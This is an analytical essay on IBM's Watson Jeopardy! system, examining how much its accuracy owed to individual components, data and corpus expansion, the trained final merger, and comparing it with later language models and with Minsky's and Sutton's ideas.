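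Watson's hand-written rules for sorting clues missed many puzzles. In a test on 3,571 clues from 66 games, 97.7 percent of the clues that Watson labelled as puzzles were puzzles, but it recognised only 52.5 percent of all the puzzles in the set. Many of the puzzles it missed belonged to types so rare that nobody had written a rule for them, such as clues that require converting Roman numerals.

More general rules split complicated clues that weren't puzzles into parts. One clue says that an archaic term for an annoying child can also mean a rogue or scamp. A single sentence in the corpus is unlikely to contain both facts, so Watson could search for each one separately and favour "rapscallion", which fits both. *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA* (Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues) reports that splitting clues this way improved Watson's performance on Final Jeopardy clues.

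*Relation extraction and scoring in DeepQA*, by Wang, Kalyanpur and colleagues, describes how IBM supplemented its hand-written patterns for recognising relations such as "acted in" with others that a program derived statistically. Neither kind of pattern could have carried Watson. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated from 20,000 clues that even very good detection of the most frequent relations would help with at most about a quarter of the clues. In 2010, Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent.

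#### The component that checked spelling

The Constrainer had the largest measured effect of the hand-written components. It contained a few dozen classes of constraint. For a category like *10-letter "W"ords*, it activated one test for the length and another for the initial W. It then marked every candidate answer as passing or failing, and the final merger combined that mark with all the other scores.

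When Prager and colleagues removed the Constrainer and retrained Watson, accuracy on the 3,571 clues fell from 70.5 to 68.7 percent. The entire drop came from the 561 clues on which the Constrainer had detected a constraint, where accuracy fell from 75.0 to 63.6 percent. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

The loss of 1.8 points seems to contradict the finding that no single evidence scorer was worth a full point. The most likely explanation is that Brown and colleagues didn't count the Constrainer as an evidence scorer, since it also reads the clue and category for constraints before any candidates exist. If they did count it, their statement was too strong.

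The Constrainer could also learn during a game. Contestants find out the right answer after each clue, so Watson could compare the answers so far with constraints that it had failed to notice in the category's title. Suppose that a constraint applies to a category with probability π and that a share q of all answers would satisfy it by accident. In the simplest version of this calculation, if the first n answers all satisfy it, the probability that the constraint is real becomes

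π / (π + (1 − π)qⁿ).

If π is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, for example, this probability is 9 percent after one answer, 91 percent after two and 99.9 percent after three. IBM calculated the chance frequencies from about 75,000 past answers, and Watson activated a constraint once its probability passed 96 percent. In one category, Watson inferred after three answers that every answer had to contain four letter I's. People had written the possible constraints, but Watson used the data to choose which one to apply.

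Prager and colleagues tested the learned constraints on 122 categories, each with one right answer and one made-up wrong answer. Adding the constraints made the Constrainer reject 16 more wrong answers and one more right answer.

Watson's pun tests contributed far less. They raised accuracy by 2.5 points on the 1 percent of clues where Watson detected a pun, or 0.025 points over all clues.

#### Wagering

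*Jeopardy!* fans have rules of thumb for betting, such as "Clavin's Rule", based partly on simple arithmetic. If the leader has $15,000 before the final clue and the nearest rival has $10,000, the leader should consider betting slightly more than $5,000, because a rival who bets everything and is right will finish with $20,000.

Watson's betting was more elaborate than this. IBM built statistical models of players and games, analysed particular situations with game theory, and used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its strategy through trial and error. Only four clues in each game involve a bet. One bad bet can still lose a match, but betting doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

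### What an ablation can show

These losses don't measure how clever each component was. The Constrainer's letter counting was one of the easiest things Watson did, but it had a large effect because constraints are common and probably because few other components could do its job. Prager and colleagues point out that these constraints are of little use in a search, since texts that mention Algeria rarely say that it starts and ends with an A. Comparing the grammar of two sentences is much harder than counting letters, but removing a scorer that does it may change little if cruder scorers usually favour the same answer.

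The psychologist Richard Gregory warned about experiments of this kind in *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961). Removing any of several resistors from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't make the resistors howl suppressors. A resistor limits the current in part of a circuit. Without it, the amplifier may start to amplify its own output, and the howl comes from the remaining parts working in a circuit that nobody designed. Gregory thought neurophysiologists made this mistake when damage to part of the brain released some activity and they called the part a "suppressor region".

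The same reasoning applies to Watson's wrong answers. If Watson lost its date scorer and then named Thoreau as the Andalusian tax collector, that answer would result from the remaining scorers. The missing scorer compared dates and contained nothing specific to Thoreau.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this kind of inference on a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked which games still started. For 1,565 of the transistors, this made no difference to any game, and for another 1,560 it stopped all three.

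Disabling some of the remaining few hundred transistors stopped just one game. Each transistor does a tiny part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game may need to start and another may not. A researcher who knew only these results might conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but the chip's designers finished it in 1975, six years before the game came out.

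IBM's engineers knew what each scorer was for because they had written it. The experiment added only how much Watson's accuracy depended on a scorer with everything else in place, which was 1.9 points for the geography scorer. The size of such a loss also depends on how a system's parts are connected. Many of the chip's transistors work in chains, where one failure can stop everything that follows. Watson's scorers worked side by side on the same candidates, so when one was missing, the final merger could still use the other 49.

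## How much of the performance came from data?

Running the same programs, Watson answered 59.0 percent of unseen clues correctly when it could search only Wikipedia, and 70.4 percent with the larger corpus that IBM built for it. The gain of 11.4 points is more than ten times what any single evidence scorer contributed to the full system. This comparison slightly overstates the importance of the data, because the extra text came from many sources while each scorer was measured alone. When IBM removed all 50 scorers together, accuracy fell by 21.1 points.

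Three kinds of data went into building Watson. The corpus supplied the facts. IBM's researchers used about 25,000 training questions to set the final merger's weights. They also read a set of development clues to see where Watson went wrong, which gave them ideas for new components and new texts.

Ferrucci and Brown (2012) write in *AdaptWatson* that sufficient data is "absolutely key" to training and testing the system, and that general algorithms are very hard to develop without it. Watson's algorithms therefore came partly from the clues that prompted people to write them.

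### Why an encyclopedia suits *Jeopardy!*

The organisers of evaluations such as TREC gave every team a collection of documents to search, so researchers had paid little attention to how to choose one. *Jeopardy!* comes with no collection. Searching the whole web in three seconds would have taken far too much hardware, and more text doesn't always help. *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* cites an earlier experiment in which a system needed more than 50 gigabytes of web pages to beat its results with a 3-gigabyte reference collection. Its performance fell when the web collection grew beyond about 500 gigabytes.

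IBM's researchers started with Wikipedia, because its volunteers and the writers of *Jeopardy!* both tend to choose topics of general interest. In a random sample of 3,500 clues, all but 4.53 percent of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. The exceptions included lists ("Indiana, Wisconsin, and Ohio"), made-up answers to puzzles, and phrases such as "get your dog to heel".

Titles work well because a clue usually gives facts about a thing whose name is the answer, while an encyclopedia article gives facts about the thing named in its title. Watson could find Merle Haggard this way. Other clues contain the useful title themselves. For example, to find the country that Aleksander Kwasniewski led from 1995, Watson could look in the article about him, whose first sentence mentions Poland.

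This isn't unique to *Jeopardy!*. Chu-Carroll and Fan found that 98 percent of the non-numeric answers to their TREC questions were also Wikipedia titles. In *Explaining Watson*, Zadrozny, de Paiva and Moss (2015) ask what would happen with other questions, such as those whose answers must be pieced together from several documents. Zadrozny had worked on Watson's corpus at IBM.

Watson also used the links that Wikipedia's editors had made. In a passage about Neapolitan pizza, the editors had linked "water buffalo" but not "ingredients", which is a much less plausible quiz answer. When Chu-Carroll and Fan took every Wikipedia title in a set of passages as a candidate, they got 274 candidates per clue, which included the right answer for 65.5 percent of clues. When they used the links and a few related records instead, they got 94 candidates per clue, which included the right answer for 64.8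 percent. Thousands of people had already marked what was worth looking up, so IBM didn't need to write a program to do it.

An article with a suitable title may not contain the facts in the clue. When Wikipedia was its only source, Watson included the right answer among its candidates for only 77.1 percent of clues.

### How IBM enlarged the corpus

The researchers looked for gaps in the corpus by studying the questions the system failed on. In early 2008, when the right answer never became a candidate, the cause was missing text in about half of the cases and poor searching in the other half. Some gaps affected whole classes of clue, such as quotations, Bible trivia and clues that give a definition and ask for the word, so the team added Wiktionary, Wikiquote, several editions of the Bible and popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Later failures tended to involve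 single facts missing from topics the corpus already covered, so the team added further general encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles.

Before adopting a source, the team ran Watson with and without it. The new text added some right answers to the candidate pool, but irrelevant passages pushed others down the search results and out of the pool. The team kept the source if it added more right answers than it removed.

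IBM also rewrote many of its texts to suit Watson's programs. The researchers turned Shakespeare's works into several sets of documents, including one where each document contained all of one character's lines, with the character's name as its title. They turned dictionary definitions into full sentences, such as "A program is a set of structured activities", because the logical-form scorer works best on sentences that contain both the candidate answer and the clue's words. An engineer could instead have programmed the scorer to handle dictionary entries, and the same improvement would then have counted as a better algorithm rather than better data.

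A program did the rest of the enlarging. It started from the 300,000 Wikipedia articles that other articles linked to most, the 100,000 most common words in Wiktionary and some smaller encyclopedias. The team had checked on 32,000 old clues that popular topics were much more likely than others to be answers. For each topic, the program worked through four steps:

1. It ran a web search and fetched up to 100 pages.
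2. It split the pages into pieces of about a paragraph.
3. It estimated how relevant each piece was to the topic, using a statistical model that IBM had trained on pieces labelled by hand for 15 Wikipedia articles.
4. It dropped pieces that were irrelevant or repetitive and combined the rest into a new document on the topic.

The new document on Tourette syndrome contained sentences from different websites about tics, swearing and grunting. Together they covered nearly every word of a test question about a rare neurological disease with those symptoms, and Watson then answered it correctly. The program also made mistakes, such as putting a paragraph mostly about the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley into the document on the novelist Aldous Huxley.

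IBM measured the effect on 3,508 unseen clues, leaving out puzzles with made-up answers. Some of the figures below are calculated from the gains and percentages the researchers published.

| Text that Watson could search | Size | Right answer among candidates | Ranked first when among candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 13 GB | 77.1% | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| With chosen and rewritten sources | about 25 GB | 84.7% | 78.7% | about 67% |
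| With automatic expansion as well | 59 GB | 87.5% | about 80% | 70.4% |

Most of the gain came from finding more right answers. If Watson had still ranked 76.5 percent of the right answers it found in first place, the larger candidate pool alone would have raised accuracy to about 67 percent, which accounts for 8 of the 11.4 points. The other 3 or so points came from better ranking. The scorers had not changed, but they had better passages to score. An encyclopedia rarely states a fact twice, while web pages repeat it in different words, and one version may closely resemble the clue.

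The gains depend on the order in which IBM added the text. Automatic expansion added between 3 and 4 points when Watson already had the chosen sources. Expanding Wikipedia alone did about as well as using all the chosen sources together, which had added nearly 8 points. The two methods must have supplied many of the same facts, much as Watson's scorers often supported the same answers.

The experiment measures only part of what data contributed to Watson's performance. Most of the scorers used other resources, such as databases, which IBM left in place throughout. The experiment also started with an encyclopedia of 3.5 million articles, and Watson could have answered very little without any text.

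Better search methods made about as much difference as more text. With ordinary passage search on Wikipedia, the right answer reached the candidate pool for 64.7 percent of clues. The methods that use titles raised this to 77.1 percent with the same text, a gain of 12.4 points, compared with 10.4 from the 46 gigabytes that IBM added afterwards. Gains from the new text were harder to achieve, since it could help only with clues that the better search had missed.

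### Why databases answered so few clues

According to Ferrucci and colleagues, Watson could answer fewer than 2 percent of clues simply by looking them up in a database. It had several databases, including DBpedia, which holds facts taken from Wikipedia. Unlike an encyclopedia, a database stores facts in a form that a program can use without reading prose.

Chu-Carroll and colleagues explain how a lookup can fail. The clue has to involve a relation that Watson was built to recognise, such as "acted in" or "author of". The 20 most common relations appeared in about 11 percent of clues. Watson recognised about 60 percent of those, matched the name in the clue to the right database entry about 80 percent of the time, and had a database with the necessary fact about 80 percent of the time. If these chances are independent, the share of clues for which a lookup returns the right answer is

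0.11 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percent. The measured figure was 3.53 percent.

Even when the lookup returned the right answer, it usually returned others too. A lookup of Robert Redford's films returns dozens of titles. Adding Paul Newman narrows the list to two, *The Sting* and *Butch Cassidy and the Sundance Kid*, but the database entry for "acted in" can't show which is about Depression-era grifters. This probably explains much of the gap between 3.53 percent, which counts every clue where the lookup proposed the right answer, and the lower figure from Ferrucci and colleagues.

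Missing facts were a small part of what limited the databases' usefulness. The databases covered about four fifths of what Watson needed for the common relations, but most clues involved something else, and Watson often couldn't turn a clue into a database query. Plain text was more useful because a search engine can match a clue to a passage without identifying the relation in the clue first.

### What the training questions supplied

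Gondek and colleagues thought that working out the final merger's weights by hand would have been difficult, if not impossible. The training questions made it possible to fit them automatically.

Even 25,000 questions included few examples of the rarer kinds of clue. A kind that makes up 0.7 percent of the game would have about 175 examples, fewer than the merger's 550 features. For these kinds, the merger therefore also used what it had learned from other clues.

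It is harder to say how much accuracy depended on having so many questions. Zadrozny and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in 2015. They counted about 200,000 available clues with answers, of which IBM had used about 50,000 for training and testing. Researchers could test this directly by training the merger on 1,000 questions, then 5,000, then 25,000, and comparing the results.

Some indirect evidence comes from IBM's test of the system on a different task. In mid-2008, Ferrucci and colleagues tried DeepQA on TREC questions, which are typically as simple as "What is the capital of Japan?" Without any changes, it answered about 35 percent correctly, compared with more than 50 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues at the time.

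IBM and Carnegie Mellon University then spent a few weeks adapting DeepQA to TREC. They added components from two older systems, PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, that identify the type of answer a TREC question requires and pick out candidates of that type. They also trained a new ranking model on TREC questions. Accuracy rose to over 60 percent, whereas the older systems, which were designed for TREC, had each scored below 50 percent on it.

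This is good evidence that the architecture could be adapted quickly. It can't show whether the new components or the new training questions accounted for the change in performance, because the team changed both. Separating their effects would take four measurements (with neither change, with each change alone, and with both), and Ferrucci and colleagues report two.

| | Weights from *Jeopardy!* questions | Weights from TREC questions |
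|---|---|---|
| **Original components** | about 35% | not reported |
| **TREC components added** | not reported | over 60% |

If the original components had reached 55 percent with TREC weights, the training data would account for most of the improvement. If they had stayed near 35 percent, the new components would have been essential. Each change might also have achieved little alone, since new components are of limited use until the ranking model has learned how reliable their candidates are.

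IBM repeated the experiment in 2010. Accuracy on TREC questions rose from 51 percent before adaptation to 67 percent after it, nearly as high as on *Jeopardy!* clues. Unlike in the first experiment, the ranking model also reused some of what it had learned from *Jeopardy!* questions.

The starting point had risen by 16 points in two years, although the team had been working on a different task. Much of what IBM added for *Jeopardy!* was evidently useful for factual questions in general. But the corpus, the components and the weights had all changed, so this improvement doesn't show how much each contributed either.

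Chu-Carroll and Fan's results suggest where an unadapted system loses accuracy. Watson's search stage found the right answer about equally often for *Jeopardy!* clues and TREC questions, yet Watson answered 59.3 percent of the clues correctly and only 49.4 percent of the questions. When the search had found the right answer, Watson ranked it first 79 percent of the time for *Jeopardy!* but only 68 percent of the time for TREC. The loss therefore came after the search, in the scoring and merging. Weights that suited *Jeopardy!* are a likely cause, but the scorers may be another, since people developed many of them using *Jeopardy!* clues.

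### The case for putting data first

The strongest reason to credit the data comes from language models that IBM didn't build. A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) tested whether such a model could answer factual questions without looking anything up, a task the paper calls closed-book question answering.

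Researchers took a language model called T5, trained it further on questions and answers, and then tested it on new questions. The model had no corpus to search, no list of candidates and no hand-built evidence scorers. Performance improved with the size of the model, and the largest version had about 11 billion weights. *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) reports that this version scored 51.0 and 60.5 percent on two sets of questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. These scores can't be compared directly with Watson's 71 percent, because the questions and the marking were different.

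T5 is now mainly of historical interest. Language models have since become far larger and much better at general knowledge, and anyone who wanted a machine to answer *Jeopardy!* clues in 2026 would start with one of them. If text and a general learning method are enough, Watson's scorers may have been just an elaborate way of extracting what was already in the text.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more generally, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and general methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake these programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Watson's hand-written patterns for recognising relations are the kind of built-in knowledge he described.

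However, the essay supports a slightly different claim from the one about data. Sutton contrasts built-in human knowledge with general methods that improve with more computation. He names two such methods, learning and search (exploring possible moves or solutions, not looking up documents), and both are algorithms. His argument would count against Watson's hand-written rules, but not against the learning algorithm in its final merger. It also concerns which approach wins over decades, and a rule that later becomes obsolete can still have been useful in its time.

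The same is true of the comparison with language models. Language models can answer trivia questions without Watson's scorers, so the scorers aren't necessary for the task. But this doesn't show that they did nothing in Watson, which lost accuracy when IBM removed them.

Language models also need a procedure for turning text into answers. For T5, researchers chose a design for the network, trained it to fill in missing words, and then trained it further on questions. This procedure is less visible than Watson's because it contains few rules about language or quiz shows. The contribution of a particular text is also harder to see, because the model doesn't retrieve a passage that someone could check.

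The experiments in *Knowledge Prompts* vary the model and the stored facts separately. Google trained the different sizes of T5 on the same web text. On one of the TriviaQA sets, the three smaller versions scored 21.4, 27.1 and 32.0 percent, from smallest to largest. Since their training text was the same, the improvement came from the larger networks.

The researchers also kept the network the same and gave it more facts, as learned numbers added to its input. On a set of questions about particular people, places and things, this raised the middle version's score from 25.4 to 33.1 percent. The smallest version scored 30.8 percent with the added facts, higher than the 26.7 percent the largest version scored without them. On TriviaQA, the added facts raised scores by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, so their value depended on the questions as well as on the network.

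## What did combining the parts add?

Watson's evidence was of little use until the final merger combined it, but a more sophisticated merger improved the results only modestly. When IBM substituted a much simpler trained merger, Watson's accuracy fell by about 4.5 percentage points. The published experiments don't include a version with the same parts and no trained merger, so the case for combining the parts also depends on the systems IBM tried before Watson and on the mathematics of weak evidence.

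### Good parts in an older design

PIQUANT got only 13 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues right, but it was a good system for its time. Ferrucci and colleagues report that four people had worked on it for six years, and that it answered about 33 percent of TREC questions correctly, which put it near the top of the field. The texts it searched contained the right answer for more than 90 percent of the test clues, so missing answers don't explain its low score on *Jeopardy!*. However, a text can contain an answer without connecting it to anything in the clue. OpenEphyra did about as badly, and its confidence scores were too unreliable to show which clues it should skip.

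IBM first tried to add better parts. The team spent months implementing published algorithms for a standard pipeline, which determined the type of answer, searched for text and then selected an answer. Early mistakes are hard to undo in such a pipeline. If the first stage wrongly classifies the answer as a person, the system may never consider the novel that is the right answer. DeepQA's components instead pass on scores for the final merger to weigh, without committing to an answer.

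IBM adopted DeepQA in late 2007, but its first complete version also performed poorly, according to Ferrucci and Brown. By the end of 2008, when Watson attempted only the 70 percent of clues it was most confident about, it got about 70 percent of those right. By 2010, its accuracy at the same attempt rate had reached about 85 percent. The basic architecture stayed the same throughout, while the team kept adding components and texts and improving the merger.

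These comparisons suggest that Watson needed both good parts and a good way to combine them. But the comparisons are rough, because PIQUANT was adapted to *Jeopardy!* for four weeks, while about 20 people worked on Watson for years.

IBM's work on TREC questions comes closer to trying the same parts in two designs. The team added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra to DeepQA, which then did better than either older system. The two sets of components classified answers in different ways, but nobody had to reconcile the classifications, because the retrained ranking model learned how much each score should count. But DeepQA also had its own search methods and scorers, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the new design.

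### What the builders meant by combination

Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues wrote that combining their techniques mattered far more than any one of them. Afterwards, Ferrucci told Communications of the ACM that "the breakthrough is how we pulled everything together", and added that the project would have failed without a rigorous scientific method and systems engineering. So pulling everything together included the common format for scores, the weekly tests of the whole system and the rules for deciding which components to keep, as well as the formula in the final merger.

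In slides from 2010, Ferrucci and colleagues compare the system to a marketplace. A researcher can publish an algorithm because it does well on its own, but in Watson it had to improve on what all the other components already did. It also had to be worth using over simpler methods that needed fewer resources. They warn researchers that "your pet idea may be diminished" once it is integrated with many others.

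The effect of combining the parts is harder to isolate because the 50 evidence scorers in the final system were mostly ones that had proved useful alongside others. An experiment that replaces the merger but keeps those scorers therefore keeps some of the benefit of choosing them that way.

Watson's builders also credited the parts. Ferrucci wrote that developing competing algorithms that took different approaches to the same clues produced "a big jump in capability". Lillian Lee, a computer scientist at Cornell University, emphasised integration. Some observers had dismissed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as brute force after it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Lee told Communications of the ACM that this criticism didn't apply to Watson, because it had to determine how to assess and integrate diverse responses.

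### How the final merger turned scores into a confidence

The final merger is the part of the combination that IBM measured most directly. Gondek and colleagues describe how it turned up to 550 features of each candidate answer into a single confidence. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that computes

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₅₅₀x₅₅₀.

Each x is one feature of the candidate, such as its score from the logical-form scorer, and each β is that feature's weight. The constant β₀ sets the confidence when all the features are zero. The confidence is one half when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows. Training finds the weights that bring f(x) as close as possible to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Watson then ranked the candidates by their confidence.

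The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other learning methods, but logistic regression consistently did better. It needed little manual tuning, which mattered because the team retrained the merger for each of more than 7,000 experiments.

#### Preparing the features

The formula needs one value for each feature, but a candidate may appear in many passages, each with its own score. For scorers that give a high score only when a passage contains clear evidence, Watson could take the best score. For many others it used a "decaying sum", which adds the best score, half the second best, a quarter of the third best and so on. This favours a few good passages over many poor ones. Suppose one candidate has passages scoring 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and another has eight passages scoring 0.2 each. Both ordinary sums are 1.6, but the decaying sums are 1.1 and about 0.4.

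Watson also compared each candidate with the others for the same clue. For every feature, it added a standardised version:

standardised score = (score − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the candidates for that clue. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to candidates of the right type and 0 to the rest. If 80 of 100 candidates get a 1, their standardised score is only 0.5. If just one candidate gets a 1, its standardised score is about 10. Being the right type is much stronger evidence when almost no other candidate is.

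Many scorers produce nothing for most clues. The date scorer, for example, needs a date in the clue. A common solution is to fill in the average score from the training questions, but this hides that the score was missing. Watson could add a "missing flag", an extra feature with its own weight that records whether a scorer produced a score. The merger could then treat a missing date differently from a conflicting one.

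#### Seven rounds of ranking

The merger applied this method in seven phases. Later phases could use the confidence from an earlier one as another feature.

| Phase | What it did |
|---|---|
| Hitlist normalisation | Ranked all the candidates and kept the best 100 |
| Base | Ranked these again, using separate models for different classes of clue |
| Transfer learning | Adjusted the ranking for rarer classes of clue |
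| Answer merging | Joined different names for the same answer and pooled their evidence |
| Elite | Ranked the top five again with a model trained on top-five candidates |
| Evidence diffusion | Passed evidence between related candidates |
| Multi-answers | Joined candidates when a clue asked for more than one answer |

Removing the weakest candidates first made the standardised scores more informative, because the comparison no longer included answers with no real chance.

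Watson had separate models for puzzles, multiple-choice clues, dates, numbers, clues with no focus and clues that name no answer type, plus one for everything else. Final Jeopardy clues had their own model in the transfer-learning phase. These clues are rare, so the model started from the ordinary confidence score and learned how much to adjust it.

Watson could merge different names for the same answer and combine the evidence for each. For a clue about a president from Massachusetts, one source might show that "John F. Kennedy" was a president and another that "Jack Kennedy" came from Massachusetts. Merging could also go wrong, for example by treating "J.F.K." and the airport named after him as the same answer. Watson normally kept the name that had ranked higher before merging, on the assumption that the right one would have better evidence.

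In one practice game, Watson merged "sword" and "Excalibur" and answered "sword" to a clue about King Arthur. When the host asked it to be more specific, it could give the right answer because it had recorded that Excalibur was the more specific of the two.

Evidence diffusion dealt with candidate answers that are related but not the same. The answer to one clue was the country a visitor reaches by flying into Sunan International Airport. The airport is in Pyongyang, and most texts about it mention the city, not North Korea. Pyongyang therefore had so much support that it could outrank North Korea, even though it is the wrong type of answer.

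Watson could pass Pyongyang's evidence to North Korea because North Korea was the right type of answer, Pyongyang was the wrong type, and Pyongyang is in North Korea. It added Pyongyang's scores to North Korea's features, and a newly trained model determined how much the added scores should count. Only some relations justify passing evidence in this way. Japan once ruled Pyongyang, but that is no reason to count evidence about Pyongyang's airport in favour of Japan. Watson used a fixed list of relations that the team had selected in advance and didn't work out for each clue which ones were suitable.

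### Why weak evidence adds up

After the first phase, Watson had about 94 wrong candidates for every right one. A program that rejected every candidate would judge about 99 percent of them correctly but never answer a clue. The merger had to find the rare right answer using scorers that were each often wrong.

Suppose a scorer marks 60 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Right answers are then three times as likely to be marked, so a mark triples the odds that a candidate is right. The starting odds are 1 to 94, a probability of about 1 percent. One mark raises them to 3 to 94, or about 3 percent, so a scorer of this kind is nearly useless by itself.

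Now suppose there are five such scorers and their mistakes are independent, so that one scorer's mistake on a candidate doesn't make another's more likely. If a candidate gets all five marks, its odds are

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 94, or 243 to 94.

Its probability of being right is 243 / (243 + 94), or about 72 percent. Logistic regression does the same calculation by addition, because z is the logarithm of the odds and adding logarithms multiplies the odds.

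Five copies of the same scorer would also give five marks, but the last four would add no information, so the odds would still be 3 to 94, a probability of about 3 percent. A merger that mistakenly treated the copies as independent would calculate 72 percent, and Watson would buzz on answers that were almost always wrong. Training corrects this error because candidates with all five marks would be right only about 3 percent of the time in the training questions, so the five copies together would get about as much weight as one alone.

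The example makes the task look easier than it was. A right answer would get all five marks only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). Each missing mark halves a candidate's odds, because 40 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones lack it. A candidate with four of the five marks would have odds of 40.5 to 94, or a probability of about 30 percent. More scorers help, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

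Watson's real scorers partly duplicated one another. The 16 that checked answer types overlapped heavily, and IBM had to allow for this when it built models for rare kinds of clue. To avoid learning accidental patterns, these models used about one feature for every ten training questions, so a kind of clue with 175 training questions would get about 17 features. Gondek and colleagues found that choosing the features that best predicted right answers could produce a poor set, because many of them carried the same information. They first skipped some of the good answer-typing features by hand to get a more varied set, and later used a program that accounted for overlap.

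### Is the intelligence in the merger?

The merger made the final decision, so it is a natural place to look for Watson's intelligence. Gondek and colleagues measured how much refinements to the merger improved accuracy over a single round of logistic regression.

| Refinement | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standardised scores | about 0.5 points |
| Better handling of missing scores | 2.4 points |
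| All the phases and separate models | 1.6 points |
| Total | 4.5 points |

The first gain, calculated by subtracting the other two from the total, was too small to distinguish from chance. The 2.4-point gain from handling missing scores is more surprising. Watson lost less than a point when any one of its 50 evidence scorers was removed, so keeping track of which scores were missing helped it more than any single scorer did.

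The total of 4.5 points is much less than the 21.1 that Watson lost without its evidence scorers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because IBM removed the scorers entirely but, as Brown and colleagues explain, could only simplify the merger. The simpler version still combined all the scores using weights learned from the training questions. The 4.5 points therefore measure how much the elaborate merger improved on a simple one, and combining evidence at all must add more than that.

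IBM could have tested what combining the scores added by giving the 50 scorers equal weight, or by letting the single best scorer choose the answer. If equal weights had worked nearly as well as the learned ones, the variety of the evidence would have mattered more than the learning. A sharp drop in accuracy would have shown that the learned weights mattered more.

Even a perfect merger would depend on the other components for its evidence. If each feature had the same value for every candidate, z would also be the same for every candidate, and the merger could only pick one at random.

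The merger also had no knowledge of history, geography or film. It received numbers that described Nixon and Ford but no facts about either man. Gondek and colleagues explain logistic regression with the example of sorting carrots into edible and inedible ones by features such as thickness and age. The merger's formula would work for carrots too, with different features and weights.

The trained weights also contained knowledge of how reliable each kind of evidence had been on past *Jeopardy!* clues, which no person had worked out by hand. This knowledge helped Watson choose between a candidate answer with good geographical evidence and one that appeared often in the news. But it was useful only together with the scorers that assessed the evidence.

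The merger can more plausibly be credited with Watson's ability to decide when not to answer. Its refinements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over all clues, but by 5.9 points over the 70 percent on which Watson was most confident. If Watson attempted 70 out of 100 clues of equal value, the larger gain would turn about four wrong answers into right ones. Since a wrong answer loses the value of a clue and a right answer wins it, Watson's score would rise by the value of about eight clues, ignoring the other players. But the merger could estimate Watson's chances of being right only from evidence that other components had supplied.

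### Minsky's case for diversity

Marvin Minsky, who cofounded MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory in 1959, argued long before Watson that intelligence has no single source. In his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents. The section *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* attributes the power of intelligence to "our vast diversity, not … any single, perfect principle". People have many effective but imperfect methods and can usually switch to another when one fails, so very few of their actions depend on any one mechanism.

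*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built in the late 1960s. The robot had to look at a structure made of children's blocks and build a copy. It could rarely make out an object's shape from its camera alone, so it also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert found that no single method worked well by itself, and IBM's team found much the same with *Jeopardy!* clues forty years later.

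In another section, *The World of Blocks*, Minsky asks where the ability to build a tower lies if a mind consists of agents that only find, grasp or move blocks. He answers that we must explain how the agents work together as well as what each one does. He also insists that no agent may be intelligent, because the theory would then assume what it was supposed to explain. Watson's merger meets this requirement, since it only multiplies, adds and compares numbers.

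The probability example gives one reason why diversity helps. Five different scorers can make a right answer stand out in a way that five copies of one scorer can't. But Watson's diversity was narrower than Minsky had in mind. Its 50 scorers judged candidate answers in different ways and never exchanged information. Minsky's agents challenge one another, and a mind can develop new methods when its old ones fail. Watson's researchers had to notice the failures and write the new methods.

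Watson supports the claim that many imperfect methods can do better together than any one of them. It doesn't show that a task like *Jeopardy!* requires a diverse collection of hand-built parts, since language models later learned to answer trivia questions without such a collection. A defender of Minsky could reply that a trained network may also contain many different mechanisms, but that claim would need separate evidence.

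Minsky himself was sceptical of Watson. The American television series NOVA interviewed him for *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* in November 2010, two months before the match. He recommended finding 20 or 30 ways to solve different kinds of problems, along with a "higher administrative device" to identify the kind of problem and choose a method. Watson's separate models for puzzles and dates are a small step in this direction. But Watson mostly ran all the scorers that applied and weighed their results, rather than choosing one method.

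The interviewer suggested that Watson was doing much what Minsky had described. He said it seemed like magic that a machine could answer "meringue harangue" to a clue about a frothy dessert and a politician's rant. Minsky replied that a computer could find every rhyme among 20,000 words in a hundredth of a second. He was right that finding rhymes is easy, but Watson still missed most of these puzzles because it also had to find the right word for each half of the clue.

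Minsky also suggested that a machine wouldn't need to understand a question if matching five keywords gave it an 80 percent chance of being right. That figure was hypothetical, and Watson's results suggest it was too high for *Jeopardy!*. Without evidence scorers, Watson relied mainly on its search results and got 50 percent of the clues right, even with question analysis and a trained merger. Minsky's test of common sense was whether a machine knew that a string can pull something but can't push it. Watson's accuracy on quiz clues is poor evidence of whether it knew such things.

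## Can credit for a joint result be divided among the parts?

Credit for a joint result can be divided into shares that add up to the total, but the shares depend on choices that no experiment can settle. Someone has to decide what counts as one part, what remains when a part is absent, and which rules a fair division should follow. Reasonable people can choose differently and get quite different shares for the same system.

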